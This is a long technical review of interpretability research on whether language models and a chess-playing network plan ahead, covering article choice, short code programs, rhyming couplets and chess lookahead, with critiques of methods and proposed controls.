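*What's the plan?* tested the same contrast between "a" and "an" in 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers paired nouns that begin with a vowel with nouns that begin with a consonant, such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". They used ten pairings in both directions, which gave 20 noun pairs. Each noun had 13 questions for building a steering vector and five for testing it. The researchers also wrote seven neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

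To steer from "eye" to "heart", they averaged the activations near the end of the questions about each noun and took the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{x}_{\text{eye}}).$$

They added $s$ at one layer and one position before the model began to answer. Steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made that noun more common, and also made "a" more frequent and "an" less frequent. All 23 models showed the effect. Steering worked quite well on the neutral questions, but on questions that strongly suggested the other noun, it brought the target noun to only a fraction of its usual frequency.

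The researchers tried the last word before the question mark, the question mark itself and the line break after it, and reported results for whichever position and layer worked best. The best position was usually the last word. Selecting the best results probably overstates the size of the effect, but it would not easily produce an effect in the same direction in 23 models.

This makes it less clear what the vector changes. Suppose a question ends with the word "blood". Steering there may make the model process the question as if it were about seeing. The model could then work out "eye", and so choose "an", only when it starts to answer. The article would still depend on the noun, which is evidence of backward planning over one word, but it wouldn't show that the model had chosen the noun by the end of the question. The question mark is a somewhat better position to steer because it has no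 topic of its own, though its activations can also summarize the question.

Changing the article could also change the noun through the visible text, since a model that has just written "an" will rarely follow it with "heart". The researchers addressed this kind of problem in a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B. They used questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with answers that began "Now there". Of the 80 questions, half had the answer 1 and half had the answer 3, and the researchers kept ten from each half for testing.

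| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb switched | Number switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

On the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore did not cause the change in the number, and at least in this case the vector seems to have carried information about the answer.

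The other results are weaker evidence of planning. If the question about keys was one of the ten test questions, it alone accounts for 9.3 of the 9.4 percentage points in the second row. In the first row, steering changed the verb to "are" in over half of cases but never changed the number to 3. A plan to write "3" should have changed both, so steering seems more likely to have affected whether the answer was singular or plural. The agreement experiments on Qwen-3 also don't clearly rule out this explanation.

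### Looking for plans in short programs

Agreement tests need a grammatical rule that connects two words. Nainani and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any text and distance, and applied it to Gemma-2-2B as it wrote short Python programs. Their definition has two parts:

- **Future-token encoding:** a feature encodes a later token if that token is among the ten that the feature's direction promotes most strongly. To find these ten, the researchers multiply the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for every token.
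- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

The test suppresses a feature with direction $d$ by replacing the activation $a$ with $a - \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model is planning if one feature meets both conditions for a token that isn't in the prompt. The model is improvising if a feature encodes the token but affects it only immediately before the model writes it.

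Testing every feature separately would take too long, because 26 layers with 16,384 features each and a 100-token prompt give about 43 million combinations of feature and token position. The researchers narrowed the search in four steps. One task was to sort a list of tuples by their second value. The model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` is the second value because Python counts from zero.

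1. They took a token the model had written, the comma after `marks`, and searched for the smallest set of features that largely preserved the model's prediction of it. These sets usually contained 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
2. They kept the features that encoded a later token. Some of them encoded the "1", eight tokens after the comma.
3. They suppressed all the features for "1" together, since groups averaged about 50 features, and tried a range of strengths. At a strength of 80, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared.
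4. They worked backwards to find the earliest position where suppression still removed the "1". This was the word `sorted`, in the model's first layer.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1". Without the "1", adding a sorting key served no purpose, and the resulting program failed its tests.

The researchers labeled some cases "can't say" for one of two reasons. In some, the later token already appears in the prompt, so a feature that encodes it may only reflect the earlier text. In a task about divisible tuples, for example, features for "for" met both conditions, but the program already contained that word. In others, suppressing the features produced nonsense. Suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks, and in another case the model kept repeating "the". The researchers gave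 a clear label to only 24 of the 60 tasks they examined.

### How often chance would produce a match

With so many candidate features, some will encode a later token by accident. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and each feature's list contains ten. If the lists were random, the expected number of matches among 25,000 candidates for any one later token would be

$$25{,}000 \times \frac{10}{256{,}000} \approx 1.$$

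A program with 20 different later tokens would therefore produce about 20 accidental matches. Real lists aren't random, and short numbers may appear in many of them. If "1" appeared ten times as often as the average token, about ten candidates would match it by chance.

The groups of about 50 features are much larger than this estimate, but they could still be coincidental, because features active in code may promote common code tokens whatever the program does next. A fairer null model would count how many of one program's candidate features encode tokens that appear only in another program, much as Trimper and colleagues paired cells from different rats. Nainani and colleagues report neither this count nor a test with random features. Some features they found met both conditions even though only one of their ten tokens appeared later and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task. They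 attribute this to features that represent several things at once, but accidental matches could produce the same pattern.

The rule about the prompt also limits which tokens can count as plans. In the tuple task, the prompt's examples contain every digit except 1, so "1" is the only digit that can qualify.

Suppression, which follows matching, should eliminate many accidental matches, but the method tests so many pairs that some could still pass by accident. A program of 40 tokens has 780 pairs of an earlier and a later token. Suppose that one pair in a thousand passes the whole procedure by accident, and that a single pair is enough to label a task as planning. If the pairs were independent, about 54% of such programs would be labelled as planning even if the model never planned. The researchers found the same share, 13 out of 24. The actual error rate could be far lower, but without a measurement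 of it, the share of planning tasks is hard to interpret.

One of their examples suggests that the error rate is not zero. Given the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model wrote the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. The researchers traced the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction. At that point the model had not yet read what to find, so a feature there cannot be a plan for this formula. The feature may make small numbers more likely in general, or suppressing it may disturb the model in some other way. Features at later positions could still represent a plan, but the two conditions did not exclude the feature at "find".

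### Removing a plan or derailing the program

The requirements for precursor influence overlap. If suppression changes the next token, later tokens will usually change too, because the model is then continuing a different text. In the tuple example, closing the bracket ended the expression and left no place for `x[1]`. Anything that made the model close the bracket would have removed the "1", whether or not it affected a plan.

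The strength of the suppression is another reason for doubt. Removing a feature means subtracting as much of its direction as the model has added. The researchers instead subtracted a fixed amount, typically 60 to 100 times the direction, for a whole group of features at once, which can push the model well past the point where the feature is absent. They excluded cases where the output became obvious nonsense, but a disrupted model can also produce a plausible closing bracket.

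Two of their cases are harder to explain as derailment. In one, the model had to form the largest number from a list of digits, and it began by sorting them. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort", it wrote a coherent loop that found the largest single digit. That program is wrong, but it is a plausible alternative if the model is no longer planning to sort. In the other, suppressing a mistaken minus sign led the untuned model to the correct tetrahedral formula, and random damage would rarely repair a program. But these are individual examples, and the researchers don't say how often suppressing unrelated features would have done the same.

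Controlling the visible text would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could suppress the features for "1" but force the model to write the comma. If it still continued with `key=lambda x: x[1]`, the features affected the comma but were not needed for the "1", and the forward-planning explanation would fail. Researchers could also replace the features for "1" with features for "2". If the model uses these features as a plan, it should still write the comma and the sorting key, but with `x[2]`. If the change merely disturbs the model, there is no reason to expect that number.

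## Why studies of rhyming couplets reach different verdicts

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on a word that rhymes with the first line. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that nothing fits, so it helps to plan the line in advance. Five groups of researchers have tested language models on this task. One found planning in all 23 models it tested, while another found only improvisation in the single model it examined.

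### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" back through the features that contributed to it, they found an important group at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later helped to produce the word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the subject combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

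In the first set of interventions, researchers changed features at the line break and measured the probability of the last word. Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme sound strongly affected that probability, as did injecting different ones. They kept the rest of the line as the model had written it, so the effect did not depend on a change in the visible words. They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at one position after another, and this worked only at the line break.

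The model then wrote the whole line again with its "rabbit" features suppressed. This time it called the hunger "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. The "rabbit" features had been promoting other features that lead to phrases such as "like a", which fit better before "rabbit" than before "habit". In this couplet, an early representation therefore affected both the last word and the words leading up to it.

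Injecting the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems made the model end its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". If the feature had only set the subject, the word could have appeared anywhere in the line. Its place at the end suggests the model treated it as a target. However, one of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

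If each poem counts as one case, the 95% interval around 70% runs from about 50% to 84%. The injections show what features at the line break can do, but they don't measure how often the model relies on them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their tools missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

### Changing the rhyme from the first line's last word

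Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku, whose weights are private. *What's the plan?* tested open models with a simpler method. The researchers chose ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring"). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 lines from each family to build steering vectors from one rhyme to another, in the same way as for their questions about nouns. They tested the vectors on the other 20, sampling 50 second lines for each.

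In nearly all of the 23 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally produced a correct one. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "bathed in a golden light". The paper concludes that implicit planning is universal.

Steering worked best at the last word of the first line, usually in the earlier layers. This makes the result hard to interpret, because adding a vector there may have much the same effect as changing the word itself. If the first line ended in "light" instead of "wing", the model would rhyme with "light", but that wouldn't be evidence of planning.

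If the first line ends in "grab it", one model might choose "rabbit" as soon as that line is over and write the second line to end on it. Another might write most of the second line before attending back to "grab it" and choosing a rhyme. Changing the activations at the end of the first line alters the rhyme in both models, but only the first model was planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models mostly work in the second way. They had each model write a second line for 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time by a strict standard, and about 80% if only the vowels had to match. When they traced the successful rhymes, they found that features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active partway through the second line. These features made the model attend to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme sound forward.

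The interventions support this account. Amplifying the near-end features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words sooner than usual, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In the larger models, suppressing these features cut the share of successful rhymes to below 20% on couplets they had all rhymed before.

The researchers also suppressed the rhyme sounds at the end of the first line and amplified sounds from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is substantial, since these models rhyme only 60% of the time without interference, and it may be an underestimate because the rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. It meets their first condition, since an early representation causes a later word to have a particular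 sound. But the representation could simply encode the sound of the word the model has just read.

### What the models use from the line break

The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing its activations changes the rhyme, the model must have put information about the rhyme there and used it later. *What's the plan?* reports that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

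Ma and Rui studied this position in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, and tested them on another 200. In the largest models, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme well, although it came about eight tokens later on average. Similar probes on general text had done no better at that distance than guessing common tokens.

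General text is a weak baseline here, because rhymes are unusually predictable. A probe that detects that the first line ended in "fright" already has a good chance of guessing "night". The researchers also compared accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was not clearly above zero.

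They then patched activations between prompts that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often patching every layer at one position switched the second line to the other prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
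| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-12B, probes decoded more information about the rhyme at the line break than at the next token. Yet replacing all the activations at the line break never changed the rhyme, so the model was not using that information in these tests.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyme depended on the last word up to about layer 30. After that, patching the last word lost most of its effect and patching the line break became effective, reaching 63% at layer 33. The comma between the last word and the line break is a separate token, and patching it did almost nothing.

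Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. At the line break, three of these heads attended almost entirely to the last word. Changing any single head had no measurable effect, but changing all five switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they changed only the information the heads had picked up from the last word. This switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

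Patching can also create an influence that is absent when the model runs normally, as Ma and Rui acknowledge. An experiment in *What's the plan?* reduces this worry, because it removed information rather than inserting it. Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when the researchers blocked attention to just the last word or just the line break, but not when they blocked both. Either position alone therefore seems able to supply the rhyme.

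A feature in Gemma-2-9B is consistent with this account. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not to the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't respond to line breaks in this way.

Even in the Gemma models, the line break may hold only the rhyme sound, not a chosen word. Storing "-ear" there would make it easier to find a rhyme later, but the model would still have to choose between "appear" and "near". *What's the plan?* tested for a specific word by steering between "light" and "night", which rhyme with each other. Steering at the line break changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

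The larger effect is some evidence that Gemma-3-27B represents particular words in advance, but it comes from a single test line. The researchers also built the vector from lines that strongly suggested one of the two words. Lines that suggest "night" probably differ in subject from lines that suggest "light", so the vector may also have changed what the model was writing about.

### Whether the second line leads up to the rhyme

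A model that writes towards a rhyme should choose words that make it fit. *What’s the plan?* tests this by regenerating the last word:

1. Let the model write a second line with the first line in view.
2. Remove the first line and the last word of the second.
3. Ask the model to supply the missing word.
4. Count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family.

For example, after a line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma-2-9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, there is no "brick" to rhyme with. If the model still produces "trick" unusually often, the earlier words in the second line must make that ending more likely.

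In every model, the original rhyme family came back more often than the other families did on average. When the researchers steered the model to a new rhyme and repeated the procedure, the new rhyme came back about as often as the original one had without steering. Steering had therefore also changed the words before the rhyme. In the couplet about the house, steering towards "-ain" replaced "every trick" with "sun and rain".

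These changes often came late. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect at the points examined in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but significantly affected the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. This may be planning over a phrase rather than the whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test. They took second lines the model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme, removed the last word from each, and gave them back to the model with the first line. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both cases. If the earlier words in the steered line had helped set up that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line. But it produced the new rhyme about equally often after both lines.

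Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after its original line and about 60% of the time after the steered one. This gap may not show that the original line had prepared for the rhyme, because the figure of nearly 100% reflects how the researchers chose the couplets. They kept only couplets that rhymed, and the model always chose its most probable token, so it would almost inevitably repeat the same rhyme when given its own line again. A fairer comparison would sample a new, unsteered second line for each opening, keep it whether or not it rhymed, and measure how often the model found the rhyme from there.

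The test may also not have been sensitive enough. With the first line in the context, the model could look up the original rhyme whatever the second line contained, and strong steering towards the new rhyme could outweigh any help from the second line's wording. Removing the first line, as in the regeneration test, gives that wording more influence.

Steering did change the words in between. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled unsteered line did. In the two smallest models, steering changed the line no more than sampling did. The larger models also had a few features for specific words, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning, because a line can change without preparing for the new rhyme.

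Nainani and colleagues would have accepted a changed word as part of their evidence, but they found none that met their criteria. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features at any point in the line passed the test for planning that they also applied to short programs.

The researchers then examined about 26,000 features involved in predicting "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, in phrases like "had to grab". Features for "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. The model seems to have arrived at "habit" by combining the first line's sound with its meaning.

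This is a plausible case of improvisation, but it is only one poem. Haiku had features for planned words in about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues studied. If Gemma-2-2B also planned in half of its poems, a test of one poem would have a 50% chance of missing it. The criteria also require a feature to promote a particular later word, so a stored rhyme sound might not count. Finally, the researchers examined only features in the output of the feedforward layers, which they identified with an existing tool trained on the untuned version of the model.

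### How the definitions differ

| Study | Where the researchers intervened | What they changed | What they required of the words in between | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | Features for words and rhyme sounds | They suit the new ending | Haiku plans in at least some poems |
| *What’s the plan?* | Last word or line break, whichever worked better | The average difference between two rhyme families | They favour the rhyme even without the first line | All 23 models plan |
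| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier position | Features for one later word | They change when the feature is suppressed | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | Features for rhyme sounds | They make the new rhyme easier to produce | Qwen-3 plans forward but hardly backward |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break, separately | The whole activation | Nothing | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

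Three of the studies tested Qwen-3 models, and their verdicts are compatible. Changing the end of the first line changes the rhyme, so the models pass the forward part of *What's the plan?*. Some words near the end of the second line may favour the rhyme, which would be enough to pass the regeneration test. The same models can still fail the stricter test of whether the earlier words in a steered line lead up to its new ending. None of these results requires the models to store anything useful at the line break.

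Much of the apparent conflict between "universal" and "only Gemma-3-27B" comes from the position tested. *What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui both found large effects at the last word in most models, but at the line break both found a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B and little or none in Qwen-3 and Llama-3. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2, so the result for Gemma-2-9B doesn't contradict theirs.

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. Size alone can't explain them, because Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost eight times as large, apparently doesn't. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training causes the differences.

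A definition of planning for rhymes should distinguish the sound the model has read from the word it has selected to write. Of these studies, only the one on the Haiku model found clear evidence that the model had selected a particular ending and adapted the line to fit it.

### Best layers and few prompts

*What's the plan?* tried many layers and two positions, then reported the combination with the largest effect. As with probes, the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck. Suppose steering did nothing, and each of the 20 test lines had a 5% chance of producing the target rhyme anyway. Suppose also that all 50 samples from a line succeed or fail together, which maximizes the effect of luck. Even with 100 independent combinations, the best one would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding on six or more lines (at least 30%).

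Selecting the best position could therefore inflate the figures somewhat, but it can't explain why most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. A more serious problem is that it mixes two claims. A high rate from the last word is evidence that the model reads the first line, while a high rate from the line break suggests that it has prepared something for the next line.

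The 63% peak in Gemma-3-27B also comes from choosing the best layer, but patching all layers at once gave 67%, and the rates stayed at zero for Gemma-3-12B. The small number of prompts is a bigger limitation. Ma and Rui used five pairs and drew 20 samples from each. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and resampling whole pairs gave a 95% interval of 48% to 78%.

Resampling only five pairs tends to make intervals too narrow. A standard correction for small samples widens this one to about 39% to 87%. The effect in Gemma-3-27B is still clearly real, but five pairs are too few to estimate well how strong it is for rhymes in general.

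Five pairs are also too few to rule out occasional planning in the other models. A model that used the line break for one rhyme in five would show no effect in any of the five pairs 33% of the time. A larger steering experiment by Ma and Rui makes occasional planning less likely. It used ten rhyme families and 20 test lines for each pair of families. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in the relevant layers of Gemma-3-27B, and had no noticeable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

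### Separating the rhyme from the theme

Taking more samples won't fix one problem with the regeneration test. Removing the first line hides its rhyme but not its subject, because the second line is usually about the same thing. If the first line ends in "a bird's wing", the second will probably be about birds too. A model given only the second line may then suggest "sing" because birds sing, whether or not that rhyme was planned when the line was first written.

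Suppose half of the first lines in the "-ight" family are about night-time, compared with 5% in every other family. Cut before its last word, a second line about night-time might get an "-ight" word 20% of the time, and any other line 2% of the time. Lines from the "-ight" family will then regenerate their own rhyme in

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 11\%$$

of cases. Lines from the other families will produce an "-ight" word in

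$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.9\%.$$

If each of the other families tends to occur with its own subject, the chance baseline in *What's the plan?* will also be about 3%. The measured rate would then be nearly four times the baseline even if the model never planned a rhyme.

Steering partly answers this objection. It changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same, so the subject of that line can't explain why the new rhyme appears. But a steering vector can also encode a subject, because it is the difference between lines ending in words like "light" and lines ending in words from another rhyme family, and those lines will often be about different things. For some families, the researchers balanced the training lines, with five lines for each of 17 rhyming words. This stops one word from dominating but doesn't remove a subject that many of the words share.

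"Rabbit" has the same problem in the original couplet, because mentioning a carrot makes "rabbit" likely with or without a rhyme. But the topic doesn't easily explain the switch to "habit", and it explains the lines that ended in "green" even less well.

The prompts that Ma and Rui used for patching suggest a better control. Their pairs were "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". Within each pair, the first line was otherwise the same, so the subject barely changed while the rhyme did. After the switch from "grief" to "pain", for instance, one line ended with the sky having "lost its rain". Researchers could use pairs like these for regeneration:

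1. Write at least 100 pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, with similar meanings but different rhymes.
2. Sample 50 second lines for each first line, and keep them all, whether or not they rhyme.
3. Remove the first line and the last word, and let the model complete the second line.
4. For both versions, count how often the new word belongs to each of the two rhyme families.

Call the two families $a$ and $b$. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of new words from family $a$ when the original first line ended in family $b$. The effect of the rhyme is

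$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{aa} - p_{ab}) + (p_{bb} - p_{ba})\right].$$

If only the subject matters, $D$ should be close to zero, because both versions have the same subject. Subtracting within each family also removes the advantage of common words. In the example above, lines written after "fright" might produce an "-ight" word 14% of the time, and lines written after "fear" 11% of the time. The rhyme would then account for 3 percentage points, rather than the 11 points we would get by subtracting the original 3% baseline.

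Researchers could test whether the average $D$ differs from zero by randomly swapping the two labels within each pair and recalculating the average. If $D$ varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 100 pairs would give a margin of error of about three points. Near-synonyms never match perfectly (fright is usually more sudden than fear, for example), so using many pairs is better than sampling more lines from a few.

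A model that improvises could still get a positive $D$ if it ended each line as soon as a rhyming word happened to fit. The words just before the end would favour the rhyme because of where the model had stopped, even though it hadn't been writing towards that word. *What's the plan?* does report rhyming words that appeared before the line would naturally end. To rule out this explanation, one could cut the second line of each couplet after its third word instead of just before its last. If the model then finished the second lines without seeing the first lines and still favoured the original rhymes, the opening words must have been leading towards them.

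None of the five studies included this control. It requires no access to activations, so researchers could also use it on closed models. Combined with steering at the line break, it would also show whether the representation there affects the opening of the line or only its last few words.

### The carrot couplet in a newer Claude model

All the open models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. In 2026, Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, using its method for describing activations in words. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before Opus wrote the word. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which announced the method, presents this as Claude planning its rhyme.

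This partly replicates the Haiku result with a different tool, but the work comes from the same company and uses a first line that suggests rabbits. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues switched to "mouse", they changed the theme along with the planned word. Changing only "rabbit" to "habit" and keeping the carrots would be more informative. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so if Opus then wrote a line that led naturally to "habit", neither the theme nor the sound of the first line could explain the change.

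## Testing claims of lookahead over several steps

Planning a rhyming couplet requires choosing only one word in advance, but other tasks require several steps in the right order. A claim that a model has planned those steps can mean different things. Suppose a model is about to write directions to a museum that pass a church, a bridge and a park. If it holds a single goal, it represents the museum and works out each landmark as it writes. If it has an ordered plan, it already represents the landmarks and their order. If it compares alternatives, it also represents another route, and how the two routes compare affects which one it writes.

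A model could also represent all three landmarks without their order. If the landmarks come from a list of 26 places, a probe that recovers only the set will identify the right landmark at each stage 33% of the time. Guessing from the whole list would be right 4% of the time, so the probe would score far above that baseline without detecting any sequence. An ordered plan is the closest match to hippocampal replay, where researchers score a sequence against shuffled copies, and a claim to have found one needs a similar null model.

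### Future moves in a chess network

The best-studied case of lookahead in a transformer comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. The paper tests only the network, which takes a position as input and gives every legal move a probability. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares like a token. Because it outputs one move and writes no text, an early activation can't affect later steps through visible words.

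The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning line. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% while a much smaller network gave each no more than 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate.

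For activation patching, the researchers altered each position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that ruined the winning move in Leela's estimate but barely affected the small network's output. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of 61 other squares averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

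One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the paths of one type of piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square in the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

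Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. As with probes for future words, beating random weights is not enough to show lookahead. Running the probe on the small network, which had failed these puzzles, would be a stricter baseline.

The interventions are good evidence that the square of a later move influences the present one, but weaker evidence that Leela represents a sequence of moves. In the knight puzzle, h4 might matter because a rook there would give checkmate, which would be closer to representing one goal than a sequence. Jenner and colleagues did not test the third move against the same moves in a different order, and the opponent's reply had no comparable effect in the patching. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best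 reply doesn't make the first move worse.

### Familiar tactics or calculated moves

Leela might instead be matching the position to a familiar tactic. If a certain knight sacrifice usually leads to checkmate on h4, a learned pattern for that sacrifice could include h4. Patching the activations at h4 would then disrupt the pattern, and a probe could decode the third move from it, even if the network had not computed what would happen in this position.

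The puzzle selection makes simple patterns a less likely explanation, because the small network could not solve the chosen puzzles. But Leela has about 280 times as many weights, so it may have learned many patterns that the small network didn't. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, usually because the opponent captured the sacrificed piece. In the other 17% of the chosen puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the rest of its head.

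*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on a random network. The layer-12 head responded most strongly when two successive moves landed on the same square and the next landed elsewhere. It did so whether this pattern occurred at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, although some puzzle types were exceptions.

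The head works at several distances, so it is more general than a memorized three-move combination, and a network that calculates ahead could reuse it at each step. But the head seems to depend on the shape of an exchange, as a pattern detector would. It was also more important when checkmate was near, while a different head mattered more in other positions. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

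These results also don't show that the moves form a chain, in which the fifth move influences the third and the third influences the first. In one type of five-move puzzle, the head carried information from the fifth move's square to the third's and also directly to the first's. An attention head reads all its inputs at once, so the information could not have passed through both links of a chain within that head. The fifth move may therefore influence the first without depending on the network's representation of the third.

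A newer version of Leela provides evidence for the pattern reading. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn that plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects that pawn had nearly the same effect. A network that reliably calculated even one move ahead would find the checkmate in both positions. The researchers trace the error to features that give too much weight to White's defence.

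One position can't show how the network usually works, but such failures are not rare. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to rank the moves at that depth. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 45.6% of these, the winning line ended in checkmate.

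The network still showed signs of lookahead in puzzles it failed to solve. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and removing the same attention weight lowered the odds of the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the lookahead works but a learned preference for safe play overrides it. When they steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

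Steering may also have made the network more aggressive in general. On a separate set of puzzles, the steered network solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Still, the experiment shows that a network can represent a winning continuation, and that this can affect the odds of a move, even when the network doesn't play it. A program that had proved a forced checkmate would gain nothing by choosing a safer move. In these positions, lookahead seems to be only one of several influences on the network's choice.

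### Comparing one move with another

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz looked for positions where Leela assigned each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where the next two moves of each line were fairly certain. Of more than four million puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

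This is what we would expect if Leela compared the lines, but the way it produces probabilities could have the same effect. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the rest. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45% and the other moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's raw score by 1, A rises to about 63%, even if the network calculated A's score without using information about B. Researchers should check whether the patch changes A's raw score, or A's odds relative to an unrelated third move.

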